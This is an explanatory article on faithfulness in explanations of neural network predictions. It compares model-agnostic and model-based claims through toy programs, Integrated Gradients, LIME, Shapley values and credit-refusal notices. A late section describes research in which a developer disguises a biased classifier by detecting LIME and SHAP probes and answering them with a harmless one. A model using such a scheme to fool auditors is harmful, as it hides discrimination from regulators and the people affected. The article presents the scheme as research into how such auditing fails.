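# Model-based and model-agnostic faithfulness in explanations of neural network predictions

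## Two kinds of claim about why a network gave an answer

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network does well on examples, and no programmer writes the rules it follows. Someone with a copy of the weights can repeat all the arithmetic and still not know why the network labelled one film review positive and another negative. Explainability, or interpretability, is the branch of machine learning that tries to find out why networks give the answers they do. Its results range from scores for the words of an input to diagrams of the components that carry out a task inside the network.

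An explanation of a prediction can describe how the answer depends on the input, for example that deleting a certain word changes the label. It can instead describe the computation this particular network used to get from the input to the answer. Researchers call accurate explanations of both kinds "faithful", although good evidence for one kind can be no evidence at all for the other.

### Encoders, decoders and models with both

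Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates the vector at each position with a weighted average of information from other positions. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. The values the network computes in these steps are called activations. Transformers come in three designs, which differ in which positions a token can receive information from.

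In an encoder, every token can draw on the whole text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained the best-known encoder by choosing 15% of the tokens in a text at random and having the model recover them from the words on both sides. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a mask symbol and 10% with random tokens, and left the other 10% unchanged, because the mask symbol would not appear in later use. To turn such a model into a classifier, a developer puts a special token at the front of the text, feeds that token's final vector into a small output layer, and continues training on labelled examples. People still use encoders heavily for classification and search, although they are no longer fashionable. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, counted 90 million downloads of the basic BERT model in March 2025.

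In a decoder, each token can use information only from the tokens before it. A decoder is trained to predict the next token, and it writes text by predicting one token, adding it to the input and predicting again. GPT-2 is a decoder, and so are the models behind today's chatbots. Weller and colleagues trained pairs of models, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same data with the same architecture, varying only the direction of attention and the training task. The encoders did better at classification and retrieval, and the decoders did better at generating text. Retraining did not erase the difference. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, an encoder with 400 million parameters beat a decoder with 1 billion that had been trained further on the encoder's task. When explaining a decoder, the "prediction" is a probability for the next token, and a long answer is a chain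 of such predictions, each depending on the prompt and the model's own earlier words.

The original transformer of 2017 had both an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the input, and the decoder generates the output while attending to the encoder's vectors (cross-attention) and to its own earlier tokens. The design suits translation, where input and output are separate texts. Decoder-only models have largely replaced it for general purposes, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes, but developers still build new encoder-decoders. In *T5Gemma 2*, Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025) converted Google's decoder-only Gemma 3 models into encoder-decoders and merged the two kinds of attention into a single operation. If H holds the encoder's vectors and X the decoder's own, each position in the decoder spreads one set of attention weights over the joined list [X; H]. An input word can therefore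 affect the output directly through H or indirectly through the words already generated, whose vectors are in X, so an explanation that follows only one of these routes is incomplete.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful. For example, if a system has an extra component trained to imitate human justifications, its justifications will be plausible because the training rewarded that, but nothing ties them to how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge consults a model that predicts reoffending and believes the explanation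 gives the model's real reasons.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, but they would learn nothing true about what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human ratings nor user performance can count as evidence of faithfulness. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, cites work in which an unfaithful explanation hid a model's reliance on race or gender, so users thought the model was harmless.

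Researchers can easily measure plausibility by asking people, but they have only proxies for faithfulness. These proxies rest on different assumptions and can produce different results, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. This is partly because researchers disagree about what a faithful explanation must describe accurately. For Jacovi and Goldberg, it is the model's reasoning process. For Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), it is the model's behaviour for a particular input. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. It tests this by comparing predictions made with and without the explanation,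 and an observer could do very well on that test without knowing anything about the model's internals.

A **model-agnostic claim** is only about how a model's outputs vary with its inputs, so it holds for every model that computes the same function. A **model-based claim** is about the internal steps by which a particular model produces its outputs, so it can be true of one model and false of another that computes the same function.

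### Three small programs

The difference is easiest to see in programs whose every step is visible. Program A returns max(a, b), the larger of two numbers. Program B returns (a + b + |a − b|)/2. Program C returns 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

| Input (a, b) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

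A and B agree on all real numbers. If a is larger, |a − b| equals a − b, so the sum in B's formula is 2a, and half of that is a. The same reasoning applies if b is larger. C agrees with A and B when both inputs are 0 or 1 but differs from them in between.

The claim "at (1, 0) the output depends on a, because setting a to 0 lowers it from 1 to 0" is model-agnostic and true of all three programs. The claim "while a is larger than b, small changes in b make no difference" is also model-agnostic, but it is true only of A and B. When a is 0.5, raising b from 0.2 to 0.4 raises C's output from 0.6 to 0.7 but leaves A's and B's at 0.5. So even a claim purely about behaviour needs a stated range of inputs. A tester who can only switch each input on or off, for example by keeping or deleting words in a sentence, cannot tell C apart from A and B.

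"The program computes the difference between its inputs" is a model-based claim. It is true of B and false of A. The two programs return the same output on every input, so no input-output test can show this, but an intervention inside the program can. When B runs on (1, 1), |a − b| is 0. Replacing that 0 with 1, the value of |a − b| on (1, 0), makes B return (1 + 1 + 1)/2 = 1.5 instead of 1. Program A has no such quantity to replace. If it compares the inputs and returns the larger one, reversing the comparison at (1, 1) makes it return the other input, which is also 1, so no change to the comparison can produce 1.5.

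Changing an activation can put a network into a state that its ordinary inputs do not produce, so the response needs careful interpretation. With inputs between 0 and 1, for example, B never reaches a + b = 2 and |a − b| = 1 together, which would require an input such as (1.5, 0.5). The intervention still establishes that B's output depends on |a − b|.

Ordinary language blurs the difference between describing a program's result and describing its steps. "The program picks the larger number" is correct for both A and B as a description of the result, but only for A as a description of the steps.

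In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two networks with identical input-output behaviour at the moment when the experimenter reads the answer. One is a recurrent network whose four units feed back into one another, and the other is a chain through which the signal passes once. Input-output trials at that moment give no evidence about which network is which, however many are run. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds in about four.

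Their general result explains why. Let D\* be the information per trial that separates the true mechanism from the nearest mechanism for which the claim is false, under the best available choice of experiments. To establish the claim with an error rate of at most α, an experimenter needs at least log(1/α)/D\* trials on average. At an error rate of 5%, log(1/α) is about 3, so a D\* of 0.1 means at least about 30 trials on average. If only input-output experiments are permitted, and a network with the same function exists for which the claim is false, then D\* is 0 and no number of trials can establish the claim. He and colleagues add that each equivalence they constructed holds only for a certain delay or set of recordings, and fails under a different recording or intervention.

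Trained models with different internals rarely compute exactly the same function, but they often compute nearly the same one. He and colleagues also examined ten training runs of one small language model, Pythia-160m, that differed only in their random seed. On a task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, all ten were 91 to 99% accurate. One attention head was sufficient for the answer in two runs, while four runs needed two heads and three needed three. In the remaining run, the smallest sufficient set that the search found had five heads. The ten models do not compute exactly the same function, so their outputs would differ on some inputs, but their accuracy on this task does not show how they differ internally.

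### The model assumption

Much of the research on faithfulness has relied on an assumption that rules out programs like A and B. Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed how researchers tested explanations and found three unstated assumptions. The one relevant here, the "model assumption", is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They described it as a working belief of the field and deferred the question of whether it is right.

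The "if and only if" joins two statements of very different strength. It is hard to dispute that models with the same reasoning make the same predictions, and this supports a sound test. If an explanation can be run, as a short list of rules can, and it decides differently from the model, then it cannot be the model's reasoning. Researchers call the rate of agreement between the explanation and the model *fidelity*. When an explanation cannot be run, people can instead try to predict the model's decision from the input and the explanation alone.

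The converse, that models with the same predictions must share their reasoning, is false for A and B. But another test that Jacovi and Goldberg found in use relies on it. Under this test, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. A method that correctly reports "compares the inputs" for A and "adds the absolute difference" for B would therefore fail. A method that reported "compares the inputs" for both programs would pass, even though it is wrong about B.

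The assumption that models which behave alike also reason alike merges the two kinds of claim. If it holds, evidence about behaviour is also evidence about reasoning, and there is no need to look inside the model. Defining a reasoning process as nothing more than the function a model computes makes the assumption true by definition. But a "faithful account of the reasoning" is then a model-agnostic claim and doesn't describe this network's computation, even though a reader may expect it to.

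Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that strict faithfulness is unattainable, since any explanation simplifies and so must be wrong on some inputs. They called for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes or no. This is a sensible way to handle approximation, but it leaves the ambiguity in place, because an explanation can be scored against a network's outputs or against its steps. "Returns whichever input wins a comparison" matches B's outputs perfectly but is a poor description of its steps.

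### Behavioural and explanatory faithfulness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* if it produces the same outputs as the model, and *explanatory faithfulness* if its steps match the model's internal mechanisms. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the algorithm a trained network has learned, so in their view an explanation that matches the model's outputs through a different algorithm is not enough.

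Suppose an explanation E is explicit enough to run, and on a given input it produces an intermediate result sᵢ for each layer i of the model M. Let xᵢ be M's actual activations at that layer. Under their definition, E is explanatorily faithful to M over a distribution of inputs D to the extent that sᵢ closely matches xᵢ at every layer for inputs from D. For program B, an explanation that first computes a + b and |a − b|, then adds them, then halves the sum matches at every step, while an explanation that compares the inputs matches only at the final output.

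Whether an explanation matches a network's steps can depend on the distribution of inputs. B computes |a − b|, which equals (a − b)² when both inputs are 0 or 1, so an explanation that squares the difference would match every intermediate value on those inputs. At (0.5, 0), however, the explanation predicts 0.25 where B has 0.5. Matching activations shows that an explanation describes the network's steps on the inputs tested, but not whether it does so on other inputs.

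Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, point out a further difficulty, which is that a network's layers need not be the natural units of its computation. A designer can often spread one step over several layers or combine several steps in one, and researchers have found mechanisms that run across layers. They propose a stricter condition, *compositional faithfulness*, which divides the model into components and requires the explanation of each to be detailed enough to reconstruct what that component does, within a tolerance ε. When the reconstruction is exact, combining the components also recovers the behaviour of the whole model, so the explanation is behaviourally faithful too. The condition excludes empty explanations such as "this part computes a mathematical function", which is true of every component but too vague to reconstruct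 any of them. The researcher still chooses the components and the inputs on which to compare them with their reconstructions. Gauderis and colleagues note that this comparison must include interventions as well as natural inputs to give a causal account.

Even mechanistic work has no settled vocabulary. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) starts from a circuit, a subset of a network's components proposed to carry out a task. It calls a simplified causal model of the circuit a "faithful interpretation" if the model's outputs differ from the circuit's by at most a set error. This is a condition on outputs, and several interpretations of the same circuit can meet it.

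### Access, claim and evidence

Explanation methods can differ in what parts of the model they use, what their results mean, and what evidence would show the results to be right. One of these does not determine the others. Lyu and colleagues sort methods by access, into black-box methods that see only inputs and outputs and white-box methods that also use the model's internals. The results of a white-box method need not be claims about those internals, and those of Integrated Gradients, one of the most widely used, are not.

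Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed Integrated Gradients to give each input feature a score for its contribution to an output, an *attribution*. The user picks a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, and the method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x. At each point on the line it takes the gradient, which measures how fast the output F would change with each feature, and it adds these up:

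$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, 20 to 300 points on the line are enough. The feature scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the change in output to be explained.

Integrated gradients normally needs access to a network's layers, because software computes gradients by working backwards through them. But Sundararajan and colleagues designed the method to satisfy an axiom they call *implementation invariance*, which requires that two networks that give equal outputs for all inputs receive identical attributions, however differently they are built. Gradients satisfy the axiom because they depend only on the function the network computes. One could estimate them by changing the input slightly and measuring the change in the output, and using the layers only reduces the computation needed.

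All three programs return 1 for the input (1, 0.5). Along the line from the baseline (0, 0) to this input, a stays larger than b, so A's gradients are 1 for a and 0 for b, and its Integrated Gradients scores are 1 and 0. B has a very different formula, but its gradients are (1 + 1)/2 and (1 − 1)/2, which give the same scores. C's gradients are 1 − b and 1 − a, which give scores of 0.75 and 0.25. Integrated Gradients distinguishes C from the other two because C is a different function between the end points, but it cannot distinguish A from B.

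Sundararajan and colleagues regard this as a virtue. They give a pair of small networks that subtract 1 at different places but produce the same output for every input, and show that two rival methods, DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, score the inputs of the two networks differently. They consider such methods sensitive to unimportant aspects of a model. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) makes the same case, arguing that without the axiom, scores might carry information about the architecture. But someone who wants to know how a particular network reached its answer needs that information, and a method that satisfies the axiom cannot provide it. Shapley values, another common way of dividing an output among input features, also satisfy the axiom. A method that breaks the axiom is not necessarily better, since its scores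 can vary with the implementation and still describe it wrongly. Sundararajan and colleagues aim only to understand input-output behaviour, and they list "the logic employed by the network" among the things they have not addressed.

The evidence needed depends on the claim. Model-agnostic claims call for tests on inputs and outputs, but these tests can disagree. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, compared four explanations of one network's prediction for a line from a film review. One explanation came from LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single input. It ranked last of the four on a metric that measures the change in output when only the top-scoring words are kept, but first on a metric that counts how many words must be deleted before the label flips.

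Shanklin and colleagues traced such conflicts to choices about which altered inputs to compare, what to count as a favourable response and how to combine the results. They also wrote a range of existing metrics in one common form, which uses only the model's outputs on the original and altered inputs. An explanation therefore gets the same score whether those outputs come from model A or model B. Testing a model-based claim requires recording activations or intervening on them, so metrics of this form cannot do it, whichever choices are made.

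Evidence about how a network works inside can establish a claim about its behaviour. For example, reading B's formula is enough to prove that it returns the larger number. Evidence about behaviour can refute a proposed mechanism that would give different outputs, but it cannot identify the right mechanism among those that would give the same outputs.

Other authors use these terms differently. "Model-agnostic" usually describes methods. *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models* (2019) applies it to approaches that work with models trained by any algorithm, as opposed to "model specific" ones. In this sense, the term describes where a method can be used but doesn't specify what its results claim. "Model-based" often refers to models that are simple enough to read. Chan and colleagues use it for linear regression and decision trees, as opposed to explanations added after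 training, and *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) makes a similar distinction between model-based and post hoc interpretability. Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to check claims also applies to the claim that a model is interpretable by design.

Both kinds of claim are about the model, not the world it was trained on. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that a model can predict a phenomenon perfectly through a structure unlike the phenomenon's own, and that a perfectly faithful explanation will then describe the model's structure.

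## Reasons for refusing credit, computed from inputs and outputs

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, a lender in the United States that refuses an application for credit must send an adverse action notice that either gives the "principal reasons" or tells the applicant that they can ask for them. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB's) official interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and a list of more than four reasons is unlikely to help. A rule that took effect in July 2026 removed the regulation's test for discrimination by effect, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), but Shanklin and colleagues note that it left the duty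 to give reasons in place.

These rules make the notice a good candidate for a purely model-agnostic explanation. A lender can tell applicants that a short credit history counted against them without describing the steps by which a network turned that history into a refusal. Two networks that compute the same function would refuse the same people, and their notices could list the same reasons. An input that enters a network's computation but never changes its output, like b in a + b − b, can hardly be a principal reason for refusal.

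Congress also wanted notices to discourage discrimination, and a model-agnostic claim may not be enough for that purpose. Tests on inputs and outputs can show that a model's decisions depend on an applicant's race when race is an input. But one network could estimate race internally from the other fields and penalise applicants based on that estimate, while a second network computes the same function without estimating race. These tests can't distinguish the two networks, so anyone who thinks the difference matters would need evidence from inside them.

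To write a notice, a lender must turn the model's responses to many inputs into a ranking of one applicant's characteristics. LIME and Shapley values are the best-known ways to do this.

### Fitting a simple model around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME makes altered copies of an input by switching some of its parts off, for example by deleting words. It runs the model on each copy and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. Copies that resemble the original get more weight. If f is the model, z an altered copy and z′ the list of 1s and 0s recording which parts are on, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

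$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

Here D is a distance from the original input x, σ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance, and Ω penalises complexity, for example by allowing only a few words. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME attributed one prediction to words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This discovery about the classifier's behaviour was useful and required no access to its internals.

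LIME's scores depend on the model and on the weight LIME gives each combination of inputs. Suppose program A returns max(a, b), we want to explain its output at (1, 1), and switching an input off sets it to 0. The program returns 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at the other three combinations. If all four have equal weight, the best linear fit is 0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b. If the weight halves with each input switched off, the best fit is 4/9 + a/3 + b/3, so each input's score falls from 0.5 to about 0.33 even though the program is the same. Neither fit gives the correct output of 1 at (1, 1). The first gives 1.25 and the second about 1.11.

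### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley, an economist and mathematician, proposed a way in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. When researchers apply it to a prediction, the players are the M inputs and the winnings are the change in the output. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the inputs in the set S are "present". The score of input i is its average effect when it joins the inputs already present:

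$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fractions are the shares of all possible joining orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

For max(a, b) at (1, 1), with absent inputs set to 0, whichever input joins first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each input a score of ½(1) + ½(0) = 0.5. The calculation uses only the outputs at the four corners, where programs A, B and C agree, so all three get the same scores.

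Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, connected these scores to LIME. They considered all explanations that add up a score for each input and asked for three properties. The scores must sum to the model's actual output (together with a constant), absent inputs must score zero, and an input's score must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination. Only Shapley values have all three. LIME can also produce them if the user replaces its distance weights with

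$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where |z′| is the number of inputs present. This weight is infinite when all or none are present, so the fit must be exact at both ends. For max(a, b) that forces the line 0.5a + 0.5b.

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, call an explanation system consistent if inputs with the same explanation always get the same prediction. They prove that the exact sum makes SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's version of Shapley values, perfectly consistent, and that LIME is not perfectly consistent.

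The scores are unique only after someone has chosen v, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, so uniqueness alone is not a reason to trust them. In SHAP, v(S) is the model's expected output given the values of the inputs in S. Suppose a model takes inputs a and b and returns a, and in the data the two are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. When neither input is known, the expected output is 0.5. Learning that b is 1 raises it to 1, because a must then be 1 too. At (1, 1), a and b therefore both score 0.25, although the model ignores b. A lender that used this v could give a factor its model never used as a reason for refusing credit.

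Lundberg and Lee's usual approximation treats the inputs as independent, which gives b a score of 0. But this requires running the model on combinations such as a = 0 and b = 1, which never occur in the data.

### The Wells Fargo procedure

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to use Shapley values to write adverse action notices, and the bank later applied for a patent on the method. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) start with a model that predicts the probability p that an applicant will default. The lender refuses credit if p is above a threshold. The researchers explain the log-odds, f = ln(p/(1 − p)), because lenders usually fit such models on that scale. They argue that LIME is unsuitable because a refused applicant can be too far from an approved one for a single linear model to fit well.

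The lender first picks a reference profile from the region where the model approves applications. It then divides the difference between the applicant's log-odds and the reference's among the applicant's characteristics. With two characteristics, a refused applicant D and an approved reference A, the contribution of the first is

$$E_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x_1^D, x_2^D) - f(x_1^A, x_2^D)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x_1^D, x_2^A) - f(x_1^A, x_2^A)\big]$$

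This averages two effects of changing the first characteristic, one with the second held at the applicant's value and one with it held at the reference value. With more characteristics, the same reasoning gives the general Shapley formula, with absent inputs set to their reference values. This method is called Baseline Shapley, or B-Shap. For K characteristics, it requires 2^K runs of the model, or about a million for 20 characteristics.

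Nair and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on simulated records of 50,000 customers, each with ten characteristics. They trained a neural network in which six of the characteristics could move the predicted risk only in the expected direction, so more missed payments, for example, could never lower it. They set the refusal threshold at 0.25 and used the 75th percentile of each characteristic as the reference, which had a default probability of 0.016.

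For an applicant with a probability of 0.294, the largest contributions came from a short credit history (59.5% of the difference) and the number of credit inquiries in the last 12 months (31.2%). Inquiries over 24 months contributed only 5.7%, although the applicant differed more from the reference on that measure. Nair and colleagues suspected that this was partly an artefact of the strong correlation between the two inquiry counts. When they combined the counts and recalculated, inquiries contributed 36.2%.

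Combining characteristics mattered more for a second applicant, whose probability was 0.858. Three of the four largest separate contributions came from measures of overdue payments, so a notice giving four reasons would have mostly repeated one. As a group, these three measures contributed 4.476, or 75.7%. Their separate contributions add up to a different total, 4.546, because the Shapley value of a group is generally not the sum of its members' values. Grouping also avoids running the model on some improbable mixtures, such as a reference applicant's total debt with a refused applicant's average card balance, where the model may be unreliable. However, *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes that a large contribution from a group of revolving-credit fields does not distinguish high utilisation from a high balance or a low limit, so the lender still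 has to decide which to name.

Correlation causes a separate problem when a lender retrains its model. Two models can predict equally well but rank a pair of correlated characteristics in opposite orders. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked in the Lean language, that no ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete, because one fixed ranking of the pair cannot be right about both models. This need not be a problem for a notice, which has to be faithful only to the model that refused the applicant. But it does mean that someone who applies again after retraining, with an unchanged record, might receive different reasons.

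### Three tests of the same explanation

Whether these contributions are faithful depends on the test. Shanklin and colleagues compare three common tests. Each uses only a score s, such as the model's probability for the decision being explained. Two apply to a *rationale*, a set R of features that an explanation identifies as important.

*Infidelity* checks whether the scores φ predict what happens when someone changes the input. If I is a random change drawn from a chosen distribution, then

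$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^{\top} I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

A low value is good. *Sufficiency* keeps only the features in R, and *comprehensiveness* deletes them:

$$\text{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

A faithful rationale should have low sufficiency, since keeping its features should preserve the score, and high comprehensiveness, since deleting them should destroy it. (Dasgupta and colleagues use "sufficiency" differently, for the probability that other inputs to which an explanation applies get the same prediction.)

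Shanklin and colleagues built a small example in which these tests give different results. The model has four features, each on or off, and its score is 20 when all are on. Switching off one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three explanations. The rationale for each is its two highest-scoring features.

| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
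|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does better on one test, and the last two rows show how this reversal happens. With only features 2 and 3 on, the model's score is 7, and with only 3 and 4 on it is 6. Sufficiency is therefore 20 − 7 = 13 for the first pair and 20 − 6 = 14 for the second. Lower is better, so features 2 and 3 do better on this test. Deleting features 2 and 3 leaves a score of 5, while deleting 3 and 4 leaves 1, so comprehensiveness is 15 and 19. Higher is better here, so features 3 and 4 do better. The reversal occurs even though switching a feature on never lowers the model's score.

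All three results are correct statements about the same function. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement, which a user has to fill in with three choices. Their *faithfulness functional* writes a test as

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big]$$

Here ν is the distribution of altered inputs, the assessment ℓ grades the model's response to each comparison ω given the explanation e, and the aggregation rule 𝒜 combines the grades. Comprehensiveness uses one comparison, the input without R, and the grade is the fall in the score. Infidelity uses many comparisons, the grade for each is its negative squared prediction error, and 𝒜 averages the grades.

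### What the law settles about the choices

Shanklin and colleagues then worked out what test the Wells Fargo procedure implicitly passes. The comparisons replace groups of the applicant's factors with reference values, choosing each group with a probability given by the same weights that connect LIME to Shapley values. The assessment pairs the fall in log-odds with the share of the notice's named factors that were in the group. The aggregation is the correlation between the two. Among notices of a fixed length, those with the highest correlation are exactly the ones that name the factors with the largest B-Shap contributions. A lender could therefore truthfully report that its notices are as faithful as possible by this measure, but the choice of measure would still have to be justified.

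They argue that the legal setting does justify choosing a reference close to the standard for approval. A notice explains why the lender refused an application it might have approved, and it should help the applicant see where they fell short. One example method in the official interpretation compares applicants with the average among people at or slightly above the passing score. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, and they discuss using the nearest point on the boundary between approval and refusal, but their demonstration does not use one. On the log-odds scale, the threshold of 0.25 is −1.10, the first applicant is at −0.88 and the reference is at −4.12. The applicant missed approval by 0.22, but the contributions divide up a difference of 3.24, so they mostly explain why this person is riskier than a very safe customer.

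The law does not settle how to treat factors that act together. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high utilisation raise the log-odds by 4, but only in combination. Overdue payments independently add 3 and inquiries 2.5. B-Shap splits the 4 equally, so history and utilisation get 2 each, and a notice with two reasons names overdue payments and inquiries. Correcting either history or utilisation alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender's record of utilisation was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

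Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone can leave the reasons for a refusal out of the notice. For example, the function max(a, b) at (1, 1) is like a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. Changing one factor to 0 leaves the output at 1, so both factors score zero and neither appears in the notice. Shapley values give each factor 0.5, but they give the same scores for min(a, b), where changing either factor removes the penalty. An applicant needs to know whether changing one factor is enough, and the Shapley scores don't show this.

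This choice is about which facts of behaviour to report, so inspecting the network's internal steps would not help with it. The lender, who also builds the model, usually makes the choice. Shanklin and colleagues propose requiring the choices and their justification to be public, although they leave the justification of the assessment and aggregation rules to later work.

### Classifiers built to mislead LIME and SHAP

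LIME and SHAP learn about a model from artificial inputs, and a dishonest developer can exploit this. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, imagined a developer who wants to hide a biased classifier f from customers and regulators. The developer adds a detector that separates real records from the altered copies that the explanation methods produce, and a harmless classifier ψ for the copies:

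$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real record} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Slack and colleagues tested this on records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida (the COMPAS data), 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased classifier used only race for the defendants and communities, and only gender for the loan applicants. The harmless classifier used an invented feature unrelated to race for the two US datasets, and the size of loan payments relative to income for the German one. The detector was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, trained on real records and altered copies of them. Slack and colleagues built separate versions to deceive LIME and SHAP, and tested them on the 10% of records they had held back.

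| Data | Explanations with race or gender displaced from first place: LIME | SHAP | Agreement with the biased classifier on real records: LIME version | SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German loans | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

In one COMPAS example, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, while the invented feature's went from 0 to 0.42. The attack was less effective against SHAP. On the communities data, it always displaced race, but the disguised classifier's predictions also differed from the biased one's on a quarter of real records. When the harmless classifier used two invented features, SHAP still ranked race first for about a third of defendants, because SHAP's scores must add up to the prediction and tend to spread over several inputs. The attack worked even with an imperfect detector.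 LIME became very vulnerable once the detector's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, passed 0.8. SHAP started to become vulnerable at about 0.45, but only a very accurate detector hid the bias completely.

The misleading explanations were accurate for most of the artificial inputs, on which the disguised classifier ignored race and used the invented feature. They were wrong about decisions on real people, which a regulator would take them to describe. The deception therefore shows that testers must query the model on the kind of inputs the claim is about, not that a model-agnostic claim needs evidence from inside the network. Counting decisions by race on real records would have exposed the LIME version, which gave one label to every African American defendant and the other to everyone else.

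The lesson also applies to Baseline Shapley, because it mixes one person's values with another's. The deception worked even better when Slack and colleagues gave SHAP a background of all zeros, which makes the calculation much like Baseline Shapley with a reference of zero. Checking that the contributions add up correctly would not reveal the deception, because they add up for any function.

### When correct scores give no answer

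Attribution scores can mislead even when nobody manipulates them. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) asked what someone can infer about a model's behaviour from these scores. Their questions included whether a small change to an input would raise or lower the output, whether the model relies on a spurious feature, and what a person could change to get a better decision (*algorithmic recourse*).

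Bilodeau and colleagues' theorems cover methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its scores sum to the difference between the prediction and the reference output, and *linear* if adding models together adds their scores. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorems also assume a moderately rich class of possible models, in which behaviour near the input can vary while behaviour elsewhere compensates. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that inferences from the scores can then do no better than random guessing.

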